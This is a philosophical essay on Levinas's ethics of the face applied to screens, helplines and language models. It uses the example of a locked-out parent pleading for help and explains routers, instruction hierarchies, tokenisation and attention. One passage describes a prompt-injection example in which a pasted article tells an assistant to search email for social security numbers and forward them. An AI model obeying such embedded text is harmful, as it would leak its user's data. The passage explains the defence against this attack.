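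The missed call also exposes a weakness in the idea that a medium carries a surplus beyond its content. "Someone tried to reach me" is itself information, and the telephone logs it with the time and number. Once anyone states what the surplus is, it becomes part of the content.

### Can anyone test for the saying?

Suppose a charity trains its volunteers on invented messages, and one that a trainer wrote at a desk happens to match, letter for letter, the message the parent wrote from a doorstep. No one could tell them apart by studying the words, because any feature proposed as the mark of the saying, such as the "please" or the mention of a child, appears in both. Software that scores messages for distress would have to give them the same score. A defect in a text can't show that the saying is missing either, since a curt message, or one copied from a template on an advice site, may come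 from someone who is just as stuck.

This is also true of ordinary factual claims. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether the landlord really changed the locks, but somebody can go and look at the door. Critics may fairly ask what comparable check exists for the saying.

They complain that Levinas has made the idea impossible to correct. One reader claims to find a saying in a railway timetable, and another finds only a said in the parent's message. If the saying never appears in anything they can point to, neither can show that the other is wrong, and any evidence they produce counts as more of the said. The second reader is the greater worry, since the distinction would give an official a respectable way to justify ignoring people.

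A defender can answer that Levinas was not proposing a hypothesis to explain the features of texts. A contract binds the people who signed it, even though examining the ink will not reveal an obligation. On this view, demanding a test repeats the mistake Levinas warned against in his remark about the colour of the eyes, because it turns the speaker into something to check. Levinas accepts the uncertainty in "Phenomenon and Enigma", where he writes, "Someone rang, and there is no one at the door: did anyone ring?" He calls this way of appearing an enigma and says that "perhaps" is its proper mode. For Levinas, it is up to me to hold on to the call or let it go.

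Levinas also argued from scepticism. The sceptic says that there is no truth, critics reply that the sceptic is asserting this as a truth, and a generation later scepticism is back. *Of a non-saying that says nothing*, an article on Levinas and the ancient sceptics, describes how he explains these returns through the saying and the said. The refutation depends on comparing what the sceptic asserts with the act of asserting it. If the act never belongs to the same moment as its content, the two cannot be compared, and the refutation fails. This is ingenious, but it doesn't help much against the charge of untestability, because astrology also comes back after every refutation, and nobody takes that as a sign that its critics have overlooked something.

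The comparison with a contract is better, but it has an implication the defender may not want to accept. An obligation is invisible in the ink, but it depends on events that a court can investigate, such as whether these people signed and whether anyone forced them. Levinas sets a similar condition for a trace. He writes in "Meaning and Sense" that when one stone has scratched another, the scratch is only an effect unless a person held the stone, and that a forest fire is not a trace of the lightning. So a trace requires that someone passed. That can be false, and people can sometimes find out that it is by asking around, but never by examining the scratch more closely.

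This account answers the critic who said there was nowhere to look, and it deals with the timetable if nobody was addressing anyone in producing it. But it conflicts with Levinas's view that the saying comes from a past that was never present, because a parent typing at twenty to ten is an ordinary event at a particular time. Only the moral part of his stronger claim remains. A volunteer who phones the café about the trainer's invented message has made a factual mistake, because nobody was waiting there. If the parent wrote the message, the volunteer made no such mistake, but showing that they owed the parent the call takes an ethical argument, not more facts about who typed what.

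## Does a screen weaken the claim one person makes on another?

Suppose the parent did write the message, and a human volunteer is reading it on a screen. The volunteer may owe the parent an answer and still find it easy not to give one. Lucas Introna, who works on technology and organisations at Lancaster University, suspected that screens have this effect. In *The Face and the Interface* (2003), he describes e-mails from students, journalists and academics he had never met, all asking for his help. He found it easier to type "no, sorry I can not help" than to say it to somebody in front of him. A colleague handled the volume of e-mail by accepting messages only from approved senders. Introna thought he could defend such a list with eloquent utilitarian arguments, but it seemed to him a careless way to treat a neighbour's appeal.

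He concludes that screens put people at a distance but also bring him many more of their requests. The old complaint about writing was that the author could not answer a reader's questions. In a live chat the parent can answer them, so if the screen still weakens the parent's claim, it must do so another way.

### Categories already agreed

Before anything appears on a screen, somebody has chosen, processed and arranged it. An airport's departures board lists flights, times and gates because people decided beforehand that travellers would want these. A traveller may doubt that the flight to Lisbon is on time, but hardly anyone asks whether the board should list flights. Introna says that a screen presents the world under categories "already agreed", and he stresses that nobody remembers agreeing to them. Designers build these categories into data structures, rules and layouts, and then everyone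 stops noticing them. Introna takes from Heidegger the idea that revealing one thing conceals another, and points out that "to screen" can also mean to filter.

This does no harm to flights, but Introna worries about people. A manager judges from productivity figures who works hard and who is lazy, and a bank manager judges from an account that someone handles money badly. Neither has had to face the person, who might have changed the verdict. *Virtuality and Morality* (Introna, 2001) makes the same point about simulation, arguing that it turns expression into an image, which viewers can sort into their own categories without being disturbed.

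The volunteer's software might show the parent's message in a queue, with a "housing" tag and a ten-minute countdown. The tag is accurate, but the volunteer now sees a housing case and would need some effort to notice that a child outdoors at night could belong under another heading. The neighbour on the doorstep has prejudices too, but nobody has labelled the parent before the neighbour opens the door.

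The categories can also hide that there was a choice of medium. Introna imagines asking his students why they want to see him when they could e-mail. By asking this, he would be assuming that a message is an adequate way for a student to appear before a teacher, and a student who disagrees would have no obvious chance to say so.

Paper forms also have categories, and Introna admits that computers are not the only things that screen people in this sense. He thinks computers deserve particular suspicion because their categories are built into circuits, code and databases that users can't inspect. Someone filling in a paper form can at least see the boxes. This is a good reason to worry about the tag and the clock, which the parent never sees.

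The argument about categories is a stronger reason to worry about the dashboard around a chat than about the chat itself. Introna lists reports, figures and e-mails together, as if they all silenced people in the same way, but they differ on the point that mattered most to Levinas. Other people record a productivity figure about a worker, whereas the worker writes an e-mail and can write again if the reader misunderstands it. Similarly, the volunteer reads the parent's two sentences in the parent's own words, and the parent is waiting to explain them.

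### Standing beside the telephone

Another of Introna's arguments concerns bodies. Someone is using a public telephone when another person comes up and waits. The newcomer says nothing, yet the caller immediately knows that a long conversation is keeping somebody else from the phone. The caller can turn away and carry on, but only by knowingly ignoring a person. Introna says that an encounter with a body "is already disturbance", whereas a representation leaves viewers free to make of it what they want.

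The people queuing at the Lubianka had the same effect on Yevgenia without addressing her. An interface passes on the appeals people make but loses most of this unspoken kind. A neighbour who opened the door would see the daughter even if nobody mentioned her, but the volunteer in the chat knows about her only because the parent mentioned her in the first sentence. A more flustered parent might have left her out. I think the most serious loss that Introna's argument brings out is that people who can't type, or who would never ask, disappear from the encounter unless someone else mentions them. This has little to do with how strongly the parent's own words affect the reader.

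However, a person who is physically present may still go unheard. Introna concedes that people can look at someone so much through their own categories that they miss whatever that person expresses, and he mentions the violence that people have committed under the influence of racism, nationalism and religious fundamentalism. The parent might knock at a neighbour's door, and the neighbour might hear only a foreign accent. Introna also concedes that television pictures of war and suffering often disturb viewers, even though they are representations, and that some people have their only "face" in an online community.

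Introna holds that mediation makes a person more likely to absorb another into their own categories. He qualifies this claim, describing his subject as subtle shifts and fragile conditions and saying that he is probably already forcing Levinas's ideas to suit his purpose. Because the claim is about likelihood, supporting it requires evidence of how people behave, which a description of what screens are can't provide.

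### A fairer hearing for the others

Introna doesn't think the loss of the face is always bad. When he applies for a mortgage online, he becomes one applicant among many, and nobody at the bank can be swayed by his looks or colour. Levinas would have to welcome some of this, because justice requires comparing people, which means temporarily setting aside what makes each of them unique. Introna therefore thinks an interface may weaken the claim of the person in front of me while strengthening the claim of the third party.

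Introna illustrates the tension with a couple who learn at the doctor's that the woman has cancer. A surgeon could operate, but the budget has been spent on conditions that the allocation rules rank higher, such as AIDS treatment and the care of newborn babies. The rules seem absurd to her partner, because she is a particular person sitting in the room and not a general case. As the anger fades, the partner realises that the other patients are also somebody's wife, baby or brother. Levinas's justice needs both reactions, because concern only for the person in the room would give that person everything, while applying the rules without such concern would be mere calculation. Introna, following Derrida, holds that a calculation can be legal without being just.

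A screen makes it easy to go straight to the later reaction. Unlike a neighbour answering a door, the volunteer with forty chats can see the whole queue, and may never feel angry on behalf of anyone in it. Introna's remedy is that each message of refusal should fill the sender with "ethical trauma", since its recipient might have been the one person in desperate need.

This demand is too great, and it probably falls on the wrong people. A volunteer who suffered a trauma at every refusal would soon quit, and the parent would gain nothing from it. Introna's example also conflates requests of very different weight. A journalist who wants an hour of a professor's time can ask another professor. The parent could reasonably demand that somebody read the message before applying a rule to it, and that this person be able to make an exception.

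The mortgage form hides the applicant's face but still shows their name and address, and a free-text message also shows their spelling and phrasing. A prejudiced reader can infer a good deal from these details.

Introna also raises a question of numbers but doesn't pursue it. Forty families could not have knocked on the same door in one night. Even if the volunteer refuses each of them slightly more readily than a neighbour would, the chat may still get more families indoors. That would be a good reason to run the service, though it wouldn't help a family that the volunteer refused and a neighbour would have taken in.

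### Is the technology to blame?

In the 1990s many writers thought life on a screen was liberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology* quotes Sherry Turkle, who studied people in online role-playing worlds and wrote that they could try out new identities there, so an obese person could be slender and a "nerdy" one elegant. The philosopher Albert Borgmann answered that identities stay this fluid only as long as nothing real follows from them, which makes them trivial. Hubert Dreyfus argued similarly that people can't commit themselves to anything where they run no bodily risk.

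The Levinas scholar Richard Cohen objected to both Turkle's enthusiasm and Introna's alarm because he thought they rested on the same misinterpretation of the technology. In Turkle's account computers loosen the self, and in Introna's they numb it. Both accounts give the medium a moral effect of its own and leave little for its users to decide.

Cohen returned to the subject in *Plato, Judaism, Kant and Information Technology* (2008), which discusses scripture rather than Introna and takes a medium's dangers seriously without condemning it. He accepts Plato's complaints about writing and thinks they apply even more to computers. He says that once signs are separated from the people who could explain them, others can make them mean anything. In his view, a computer can hold information but can't be wise, because wisdom happens between people who teach and question one another.

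Even so, Cohen does not reject writing. He recalls the biblical story of King Josiah, who read a forgotten scroll of the law aloud to the people after the High Priest found it in the Temple. An oral tradition forgotten so completely would have been lost for good. Judaism also has an Oral Torah alongside the written one, so people read the text together with other readers. The many meanings that Plato feared then become a source of insight, because the readers check one another's interpretations.

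On this view, the danger lies in using a medium on one's own. The helpline could, for example, have volunteers talk over the messages they find hard to read. The comparison has limits, though, because a scroll can lie in a temple for generations and still be useful when someone finds it, while the parent's message will be of no use to the family after tonight.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg defends online messages more directly, denying that they are thin. He argues that two people who exchange messages have already accepted some minimal commitment to each other, or the exchange would make no sense, and that a message presents both a person and that person's social situation. This fits the parent's sentences, which present a tenant, a landlord and a child in very few words.

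The same entry draws on phenomenology to reach a more discouraging conclusion, that electronic communication can't create proximity between people who share nothing to begin with. It bases this on Richard Coyne's view that people are close when they share concerns, so a family a thousand miles away may be nearer to me than the people next door. On this account, electronic communication couldn't create proximity between the parent and the volunteer, since they are strangers. But Levinas denied that proximity depends on social or geographical distance, and his usual example of the person who makes a demand on me is a stranger.

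Introna later saw more promise in the screen. In a 2007 article with Martin Brigham, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that ethics in close communities often depends on reciprocity. For example, I water my neighbour's plants, and my neighbour takes in my parcels. A stranger who appears unexpectedly on my screen has nothing to offer me in return. Because I could easily ignore this person, I really have to decide whether to respond, and in deciding I become truly responsible.

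The ease of refusing, which counted against the screen in 2003, now counts in its favour. Both judgements could be correct. Easy refusal may mean that fewer people help, but that those who do help show something about themselves that a neighbour under social pressure does not. But the second point concerns the helper's merit, and the parent has no reason to prefer one sincere volunteer to three embarrassed neighbours. Counting easy refusal in the screen's favour is also an odd use of Levinas, who thought that the summons comes before any decision of mine. If I become responsible only by deciding to respond, someone who closes the window has escaped responsibility, not merely shirked it.

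### Proper distance

Roger Silverstone, a British media scholar, used the term "proper distance" for a relation to people on a screen that is close enough for responsibility and separate enough for respect. A viewer who sees only pixels is too far away, while someone who has read a few posts and feels sure of understanding the writer completely is too close and has lost sight of the other person as other. Silverstone thought that we are as responsible for a distant stranger on a screen as for a neighbour, and that we have to work out the right distance case by case.

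For the volunteer to say "I know exactly how you feel" is too close, since the volunteer doesn't know, and sending a link to the tenants' rights page is too far away. Asking where the two of them can wait in the warm seems about right.

Levinas could not have accepted Silverstone's further claim, quoted by Pinchevski, that a face on a screen makes no demands on us because we can switch it off and withdraw. By the same reasoning, a person on my doorstep would make no demand on me because I can shut the door. In Levinas's own test case, murder, the killer has all the power and the victim's claim still stands. The switch makes the claim easier to ignore, because I don't have to see the parent's expression as I close the window, and nobody will see mine.

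Elsewhere Silverstone is closer to Levinas. He suggests that technology may help us ethically by failing to connect us completely, provided we acknowledge the failure. A volunteer who remembers how little two sentences reveal is more likely to ask a question, while a neighbour who has taken one look may feel there is nothing left to ask.

Pinchevski finds Silverstone's account valuable but incomplete. He thinks it treats mediation as the production and circulation of meanings, so proper distance becomes a matter of how well or badly the media represent people. Pinchevski wants to know whether transmission itself could preserve something of the relation between one person and another. He finds his best evidence in recorded sound and film.

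### What a recording keeps

Writing stores what someone has put into symbols. The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler pointed out that the phonograph and the film camera store whatever reaches them, including things nobody meant to record. A recording of a singer contains the breath before the first line as well as the song. Roland Barthes called this bodily element the "grain" of the voice. Pinchevski argues that it may matter ethically because it comes from the event of a person speaking rather than from what they say. A tape holds literal versions of the traces and echoes that Levinas wrote about figuratively.

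Film also keeps marks of its own making, such as cuts and changes of sound, and Pinchevski thinks these could interrupt a film's message as Levinas's prose interrupts itself. They don't do so automatically. Judith Butler describes how the press showed the faces of Osama bin Laden and Saddam Hussein as faces of evil, and those of Afghan girls who had just taken off their burkas as proof of liberation. Butler argues that both kinds of picture hide the face in Levinas's sense. Viewers knew in advance what each picture was for, so nobody in it could surprise them. Introna's complaint about agreed categories applies to these portraits too, although they show every feature clearly.

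Butler's remedy is for a picture to make visible its failure to capture anyone. Pinchevski replies that this still makes representation the main issue. News editors also might not know how to follow the advice.

Levinas had little hope for these media, though he never asked what a microphone picks up. In one interview he said they distract people, plunge us into a kind of dream and keep us there. In a Talmudic commentary called "The Pact", he wrote that radio and newspapers make each of us feel tied to all humanity but equally alone and lost. Pinchevski adds that Levinas wasn't simply hostile to technology, since he also credited it with destroying false gods.

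Suppose the parent sends a voice message instead of typing. The volunteer hears the same two sentences, along with a passing bus and the daughter asking in the background when they can go in. She isn't addressing the volunteer, but the recording includes her, whereas a typed chat would have left her out unless someone mentioned her. To that extent, the recording restores what Introna valued in the body beside the telephone. It also restores the parent's accent, which might lead a prejudiced listener to stop listening.

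A voice message carries plenty of detail the speaker didn't intend to convey, but nobody is there to answer a question, such as which corner the café is on. A typed chat has someone there to answer but almost no unintended detail. A telephone call has both the detail and the person. People who call one medium more "human" than another often mean only one of these, and a plea for help may depend more on the other.

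Pinchevski's argument also faces the difficulty that affected his point about the missed call. The shiver in a voice is a physical effect that a listener can note, like the misspelling that suggests cold fingers. It gives the volunteer another sign to interpret, and an actor could produce the same sign in a warm studio. Hearing it may well make the volunteer more attentive to the speaker, which is valuable, but the sound does not capture a saying that the typed words left out.

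### Could the interface itself be a face?

Introna and his critics mostly ask how a screen affects the person on the other side of it, while Johnson (2007), in *Face-interface or the prospect of a virtual ethics*, considers how it affects the person using it. Psychologists who study online behaviour report "disinhibition", meaning that people lose the sense of being in a social situation and feel less responsible to other participants. Some insult strangers, and others confide far too much. They also tend to drop the small phrases that serve only to keep contact. Johnson recognises that this is awkward for any Levinasian account, because Levinas holds that freedom comes from responsibility, and people online seem to gain freedom by shedding responsibility.

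Johnson describes online communication by what is present in it rather than by what it lacks. The two people may be absent from each other, but each is bodily present at a machine, with hands fitted to a keyboard and eyes and back to a screen. While incapacitated, Johnson tried to work lying in bed and discovered how much the equipment requires a person to sit up. The words and images on the screen address whoever sits there as a user and draw that person into speech. Johnson calls this the "face-interface" and proposes giving the interface the status Levinas gave the face. In support, Johnson cites a remark in *Totality and Infinity* that implements, clothing and gestures can express.

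Johnson argues that an interface should not look like a face. Some researchers have found that interfaces with human features can disconcert or confuse people. Johnson also reports an experiment by Jeffrey Hancock and Philip Dunham (2001), who compared the impressions people formed of a partner in person and through a computer. Impressions formed in person were more detailed, but those formed through a computer were more intense and lasted longer. Johnson infers that a visible face might even hinder the sort of affinity that ethics needs.

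This finding counts against the assumption that text makes other people seem less vivid, but I doubt that it helps Johnson. A strong and lasting impression based on little detail could also be a prejudice. A volunteer might read two sentences, form a vivid idea of a feckless tenant or a heroic mother, and hold on to it all evening. For Levinas, the other person exceeds any such idea, so it matters whether the volunteer lets the next message change it, and a more intense impression may be harder to change.

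The larger proposal also seems mistaken. An interface draws words out of people, but so does a tax return, and nobody is responsible to a tax return. Johnson treats something that enables me to speak as if it were someone who calls on me to answer. The remark about clothing doesn't justify this step, since Levinas likened getting to know people through their things to burglary.

The related term "quasi-face" has the same weakness. Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, described machines that we deal with as if they were others, such as robot dogs. Galit Wellner reasoned that if a device is a quasi-other, its screen is a quasi-face. These descriptions may capture how it feels to use a phone, but they turn attention to the equipment and away from the person who is using it to reach somebody. Introna at least distinguished the person from the equipment, and a footnote raised the possibility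 that a program might have made an appeal before setting it aside.

Johnson is right on the more modest point that an interface's design affects whether its users remember that they are dealing with people. A box labelled "Describe your issue" invites the parent to write as if filling in a form, while one labelled "What's happening?" might prompt the message about the daughter.

### Profiles and posts

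Kølle presents a darker picture, in which social media leave no room for the face. He bases it on Walter Benjamin's essay about art in the age of mechanical reproduction. Benjamin held that an original work has an "aura", "the unique apparition of a distance, however near it may be". He thought photographs and films lack it because their copies are identical and can be seen anywhere. He quoted Luigi Pirandello on the film actor, who feels exiled from himself as he performs for a camera while his shadow appears before the audience without him.

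Kølle thinks that the face in Levinas has this kind of aura, near and ungraspable at once, and that a social network profile destroys it more thoroughly than film did. The company collects users' photographs, comments and likes and assembles them into another portrait, which advertisers can buy but users never see. Users still believe that they direct their own performance. A business that depends on prediction has no financial reason to accommodate what it can't predict. Kølle concludes that the face of the Other must disappear among the billions of faces on Facebook.

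This is persuasive as an account of profiles. A profile addresses nobody in particular, and it invites viewers to study details such as the colour of a person's eyes, which is the kind of looking Levinas warned against. The hidden portrait is worse, since it sorts people without their knowledge into categories they can't contest.

Kølle's argument is much less persuasive about everything else that people do on the same websites. Suppose the parent writes to a neighbourhood group, "Locked out with my daughter, has anyone got a room for tonight?" The company will store the post and may show the parent an advertisement for locksmiths, but a neighbour can still read it and come down with blankets. The company's use of the post is separate from the neighbour's response and doesn't cancel it. Kølle would have to show that knowing about the company spoils that response, and he only asks whether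 it might.

Two features of such a post do weaken the claim, both because the post is easy to copy and spread. A post to four hundred neighbours singles out none of them, so each can suppose that another has a spare bed. In Levinas's account, I can't suppose this when I am summoned, because nobody can take my place. A screenshot of the post may also circulate for weeks after the family has gone home, when nobody is waiting for an answer. Readers who have been caught out by a few of these become wary of the next appeal, which may be true.

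### Do people refuse more easily at a distance?

Introna's observation about his e-mail was only about himself. Psychologists have tested related claims on other people, and the results mostly go his way.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give electric shocks to a man who was really an actor and received none. In one series, Milgram brought the victim closer in stages. At first the man was in another room and participants could only hear him pound on the wall, then they could also hear his voice. In the later versions he sat in the same room, and finally participants had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Fewer people obeyed to the end as he came nearer. He had no means of stopping them, so their refusal looks very much like a response to the ethical resistance that Levinas described.

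Milgram also varied the experimenter's distance from the participants, who obeyed him less when he left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Distance therefore weakened the influence of the person giving cruel orders, as it did the influence of the person suffering from them. Being nearby gives someone influence over us whether or not they have any right to it.

In 2017, Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns tested a situation closer to Introna's inbox. They had people ask strangers to fill in a questionnaire, some in person and some by e-mail, with the same wording. The strangers agreed much more often in person, and the people asking had not expected so large a difference. This supports Introna's comparison, but it does not clearly support his explanation. The e-mail was unexpected and contained a link that many strangers probably thought unsafe to click, which is different from being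 unmoved by a person. The request was also not a plea from someone in need, such as a person who would otherwise spend the night outdoors.

Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley, also in 2017, studied judgements instead of help. They asked people to evaluate others who disagreed with them on divisive political questions. People who heard the opinions in the speaker's own voice judged the speaker more thoughtful than people who read the same words. Here text did seem to make speakers look less fully human, at least to readers already inclined to think badly of them. A volunteer who thinks that tenants usually bring evictions on themselves might therefore do better to talk to a tenant by phone than to read the tenant's messages.

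None of these experiments measured how much anyone was obliged to do. If the rate of helping measured obligation, we would owe more to people with pleasant voices than harsh ones, and a skilled fraudster would have a stronger claim than a shy child. Milgram's experimenter would have had a stronger right to obedience in the room than on the telephone, when in fact he had no such right in either case. The parent whose landlord has changed the locks is in the same situation whether they knock, telephone or type.

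A critic could object to this defence because Levinas described the experience of being called on, rather than deriving obligation from a principle that applies whether or not anyone feels it. I think evidence that people have this experience less often through a screen does bear on his account, up to a point. If nobody had ever felt bound by a written appeal, it would be strange to insist that people are bound by written appeals. But the experiments found only that people respond less to text. Levinas also allowed that people can shut themselves off from an appeal they have received.

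Distance can still change what a person ought to do. A reader two hundred miles away can't open a door but can call someone who lives nearby. A reader with little reason to trust a message may be right to ask a question before paying for a hotel room. In these cases the medium limits what the reader knows and can do, and the reader's duty has to fit those limits. It doesn't follow that the parent matters less, or that the reader may doubt the message and do nothing more.

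Anyone who knows that refusing is easier on a screen has some reason to guard against it. The volunteer can reread the message before closing the chat. The queue's designer can put the parent's own words above the tag and let the clock run a little longer when the message mentions a child.

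## What reaches a language model when someone types a plea?

Suppose that no volunteer is on duty, and the parent types the same two sentences to a language model. Introna worried that screens sort people before anyone meets them. Here the sorting goes further, because software labels the message, divides it and turns it into numbers before the model produces a word. The parent notices only that a reply begins to appear a second or two after they press a key.

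The model normally receives nothing until the parent presses send, and then it receives only the final wording. The parent may have first written "I'm begging you", deleted it, and then spent four minutes on the sentence about the locks.

### Filters, routers and hidden instructions

Companies run other software alongside their models. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a classifier, a small AI model, to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations at Claude.ai, including in fiction. If it detects any, a banner appears with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. The parent's message contains no such signs, so the banner would probably not appear, even though a child is outdoors at night.

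Other software may decide which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a router that chose between quick chat models and slower "reasoning" models, and it planned to send conversations that showed acute distress to the slower ones. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the system switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Under that arrangement, one model could answer the message about the locks and another could answer the next one, in which the parent writes that the daughter is shivering. The parent might not be told about the change, whereas a new helpline volunteer usually introduces themselves.

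The model also receives instructions that the parent can't see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then the application developer's instructions, and then the user's. In one example, a user asks a recipe app's assistant for the sports news, and the approved reply offers help with cooking instead. A letting agency might limit its assistant to repairs in the same way, and the parent might then receive a form for reporting a faulty lock.

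Pleading does not change this ranking. The *Model Spec* tells the assistant not to let a user's moral appeal affect how it interprets higher rules, and gives the example of someone who writes that thousands of people will die unless the assistant complies. This seems to reverse Levinas's account, in which a destitute person commands me from above, but people also work under rules that a plea can't override. A night porter at a hostel has to respect the fire limits, however movingly someone asks for a bed. If a moving enough plea could switch off a rule, someone who pasted the same plea into forty chat windows would benefit most. The assistant is still free to help within the rule's limits.

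It is more troubling that the parent can't tell what the limits are. For its own consumer products, OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information and openness about the important rules. It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

### A message labelled "user"

The application joins the instructions and the parent's message into one long text, with markers showing who wrote each part. OpenAI documents these markers for gpt-oss, a series of models that anyone can download. Each message starts with a marker and a word naming its source, followed by a second marker, the content, and a closing marker. The sample conversation has a system message with the model's name and the date, a developer message with the instruction to always respond in riddles, and a user message asking about the weather in San Francisco. The text ends just after the word "assistant"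 so that the model continues it with a reply, which in this case would be a riddle, though the user would not know why.

The parent's sentences therefore arrive labelled "user". Nobody asked the parent whether that word suited someone locked out with a child, and the parent never sees it. Introna had this kind of category in mind. The label also affects how the message counts, since the *Model Spec* treats what users write mainly as instructions to carry out, with a fixed level of authority.

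Still, the label does less damage than the "housing" tag on the volunteer's screen. It leaves the parent's words intact instead of summing up what they want. It marks those words as somebody's turn in a conversation, and the next marker makes room for an answer, which no box on a housing form does.

But the label doesn't guarantee that anybody is behind the message. The *Model Spec* describes the user role as covering input from people and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers can send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" replies that no model produced. In applications built by outside developers, the assistant "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user apart from the developer. The message that the charity's trainer invented would arrive under the same marker as the parent's. The wording might fool a volunteer too, but the volunteer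 would know whether it was a training day.

The labels also affect people who are writing to someone else. Suppose the parent e-mails a friend whose assistant reads the inbox. The plea then reaches the model as the output of a tool, and the *Model Spec* gives instructions in such text no authority unless someone with higher authority grants it. An assistant that obeyed every "please" in an inbox would be dangerous to its owner. In one of the document's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's e-mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The friend's assistant can still tell the friend that the parent needs help, which is what the parent wanted from the e-mail.

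### From words to numbers and back

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokenisers differ, but a typical one might divide the parent's message like this:

My | landlord | has | changed | the | locks | and | I | 'm | outside | with | my | daughter | . | Please | help | me | .

That makes eighteen tokens. Each has a number in a fixed list, which in recent models often has more than 100,000 entries. "My" at the beginning and "my" before "daughter" have different numbers, so the model has to learn in training that they are the same word. A common word like "landlord" usually has its own token, while the misspelling "landlrod" might break into three. The mistake therefore reaches the model, and the tokeniser can turn the numbers back into exactly the text the parent sent.

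The model then replaces each number with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Training has given similar vectors to tokens that people use in similar ways, so "landlord" is closer to "tenant" than to "banana". The model also uses the order of the tokens, since swapping "landlord" and "tenant" in "the landlord locked out the tenant" changes who was locked out.

Before attention, the vector for "me" is the same in every plea. Attention makes it depend on the text before it. The model computes three more vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update "me", it compares the query for "me" with the key of each token up to and including "me". It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in each to get a score. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the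 total, which gives weights that add up to one. If only three tokens were involved, and "outside", "daughter" and "the" scored 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model adds up the value vectors in those proportions and uses the result to change the vector for "me", which now reflects that this "me" is outside with a daughter.

Models repeat this attention step in dozens of layers, each with many sets of queries and keys. In most chat models, only earlier text can affect a token's vectors. The letting agency's earlier instructions can therefore affect the vectors for "My landlord", but "Please help me", which comes later, cannot. All of this text can affect the reply, which comes last.

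The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its list. It might give "I" 0.5, "That" 0.2 and "Are" 0.1, with the rest spread over thousands of others. The software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same plea may get "I'm so sorry" one time and "Are you both safe?" another. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that ends the turn. Some models first generate a chain of reasoning in the same way, and users see at most a summary of it.

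An appeal can survive being turned into numbers. The parent's message to the volunteer crossed the network as digits, and so does a telephone call. But the volunteer's computer turned the digits back into words before anyone read them, whereas a model computes with the numbers themselves. Researchers disagree about whether such a system grasps what "landlord" means, and *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) lists five standard positions. The tokens preserve everything that was in the text, so this disagreement is about the receiver.

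### What the text leaves out

The losses happen earlier, when the parent puts the situation into writing. The model doesn't receive the pause over "daughter", the sentence the parent deleted, or the tone in which they would have said "please". The text doesn't establish who is holding the phone, and it could be the daughter. A volunteer answering by text chat would miss nearly all of this too.

An application can restore some of the missing context. The *Model Spec* mentions the time between messages as a cue the assistant may use, so the assistant can take a twenty-minute silence into account if the software records it. OpenAI's sample conversation includes a tool for looking up the user's location. A model with such a tool could look up the family's street if a distressed parent forgot to mention it.

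Turillazzi Fornés and Trotta (2026), in *Algorithms, language, and poetry*, give a reason to take the loss of tone seriously. They follow the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that speakers don't finish a thought before putting it into words. On this view, tone, rhythm and gesture are part of what a speaker expresses, so a transcript leaves out some of what was expressed. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, a scholarly mailing list, is more hopeful, arguing that writing simplifies the "full theatre" of speech but leaves marks from which a reader can hear again what someone said. The parent's last sentence has three words and follows a longer one full of facts, and most people reading it aloud would slow down there. But they would do so because they have heard people ask for help, while a model trained only on text has only written evidence of how such voices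 sound.

The model receives the message with its wording and order intact. The parent can still answer questions and correct mistakes. The software adds each reply to the text and runs the model on the result, so a correction can change everything that follows. The parent pays attention to these words just as they would in a chat with a volunteer.

Very long conversations are an exception. When a conversation is too long for the model to process, ChatGPT shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know what is missing, so the parent could spend an hour explaining a sentence that the model no longer receives.

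### Notes from earlier conversations

Many chatbots also store information between conversations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory among the product features that surround the model, and says that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation. Memory typically works by saving notes or finding passages in old chats, then adding them to the text the model receives. If the parent wrote in March that the landlord was threatening eviction, a saved note would spare them from explaining it again while their battery is failing.

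OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate system for emergencies, in which another model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others, so an eviction alone would presumably not produce one. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

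Levinas would have recognised these notes as records that someone else makes about a person in that person's absence, like the file that can't replace the accused's own testimony. Judging by the accuracy score, some of them probably contain mistakes, and a parent who doesn't know what a note contains can't correct it. If the parent and a sister share an account, the model may receive the sister's history as the parent's.

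However, a friend who remembers last March also has a fixed picture of the parent, and nobody would prefer a friend with no memory. Levinas's concern is whether the parent can still contradict that picture. If the parent writes "that was our old flat", a good system would give that sentence more weight than the note.

### Adding a voice and a camera

The parent may also be able to speak to the chatbot or point the phone's camera at the door. The *Model Spec* allows messages to contain sound and images, and its definition of tokens covers both.

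Voice systems have two main designs. In the older one, a program transcribes the speech and the language model receives only the transcript, as if the parent had typed it. Newer models take in the sound more directly. Software typically measures the sound wave thousands of times a second and computes how much energy it has at each pitch in successive slices of a few hundredths of a second. A neural network encoder then turns these slices into vectors, or into codes from a fixed list, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. Such vectors can carry a tremor, a hesitation, a passing bus and the daughter's question in the background. Which of these they carry depends on how engineers trained the encoder, and one trained only to recognise words may discard the tremor.

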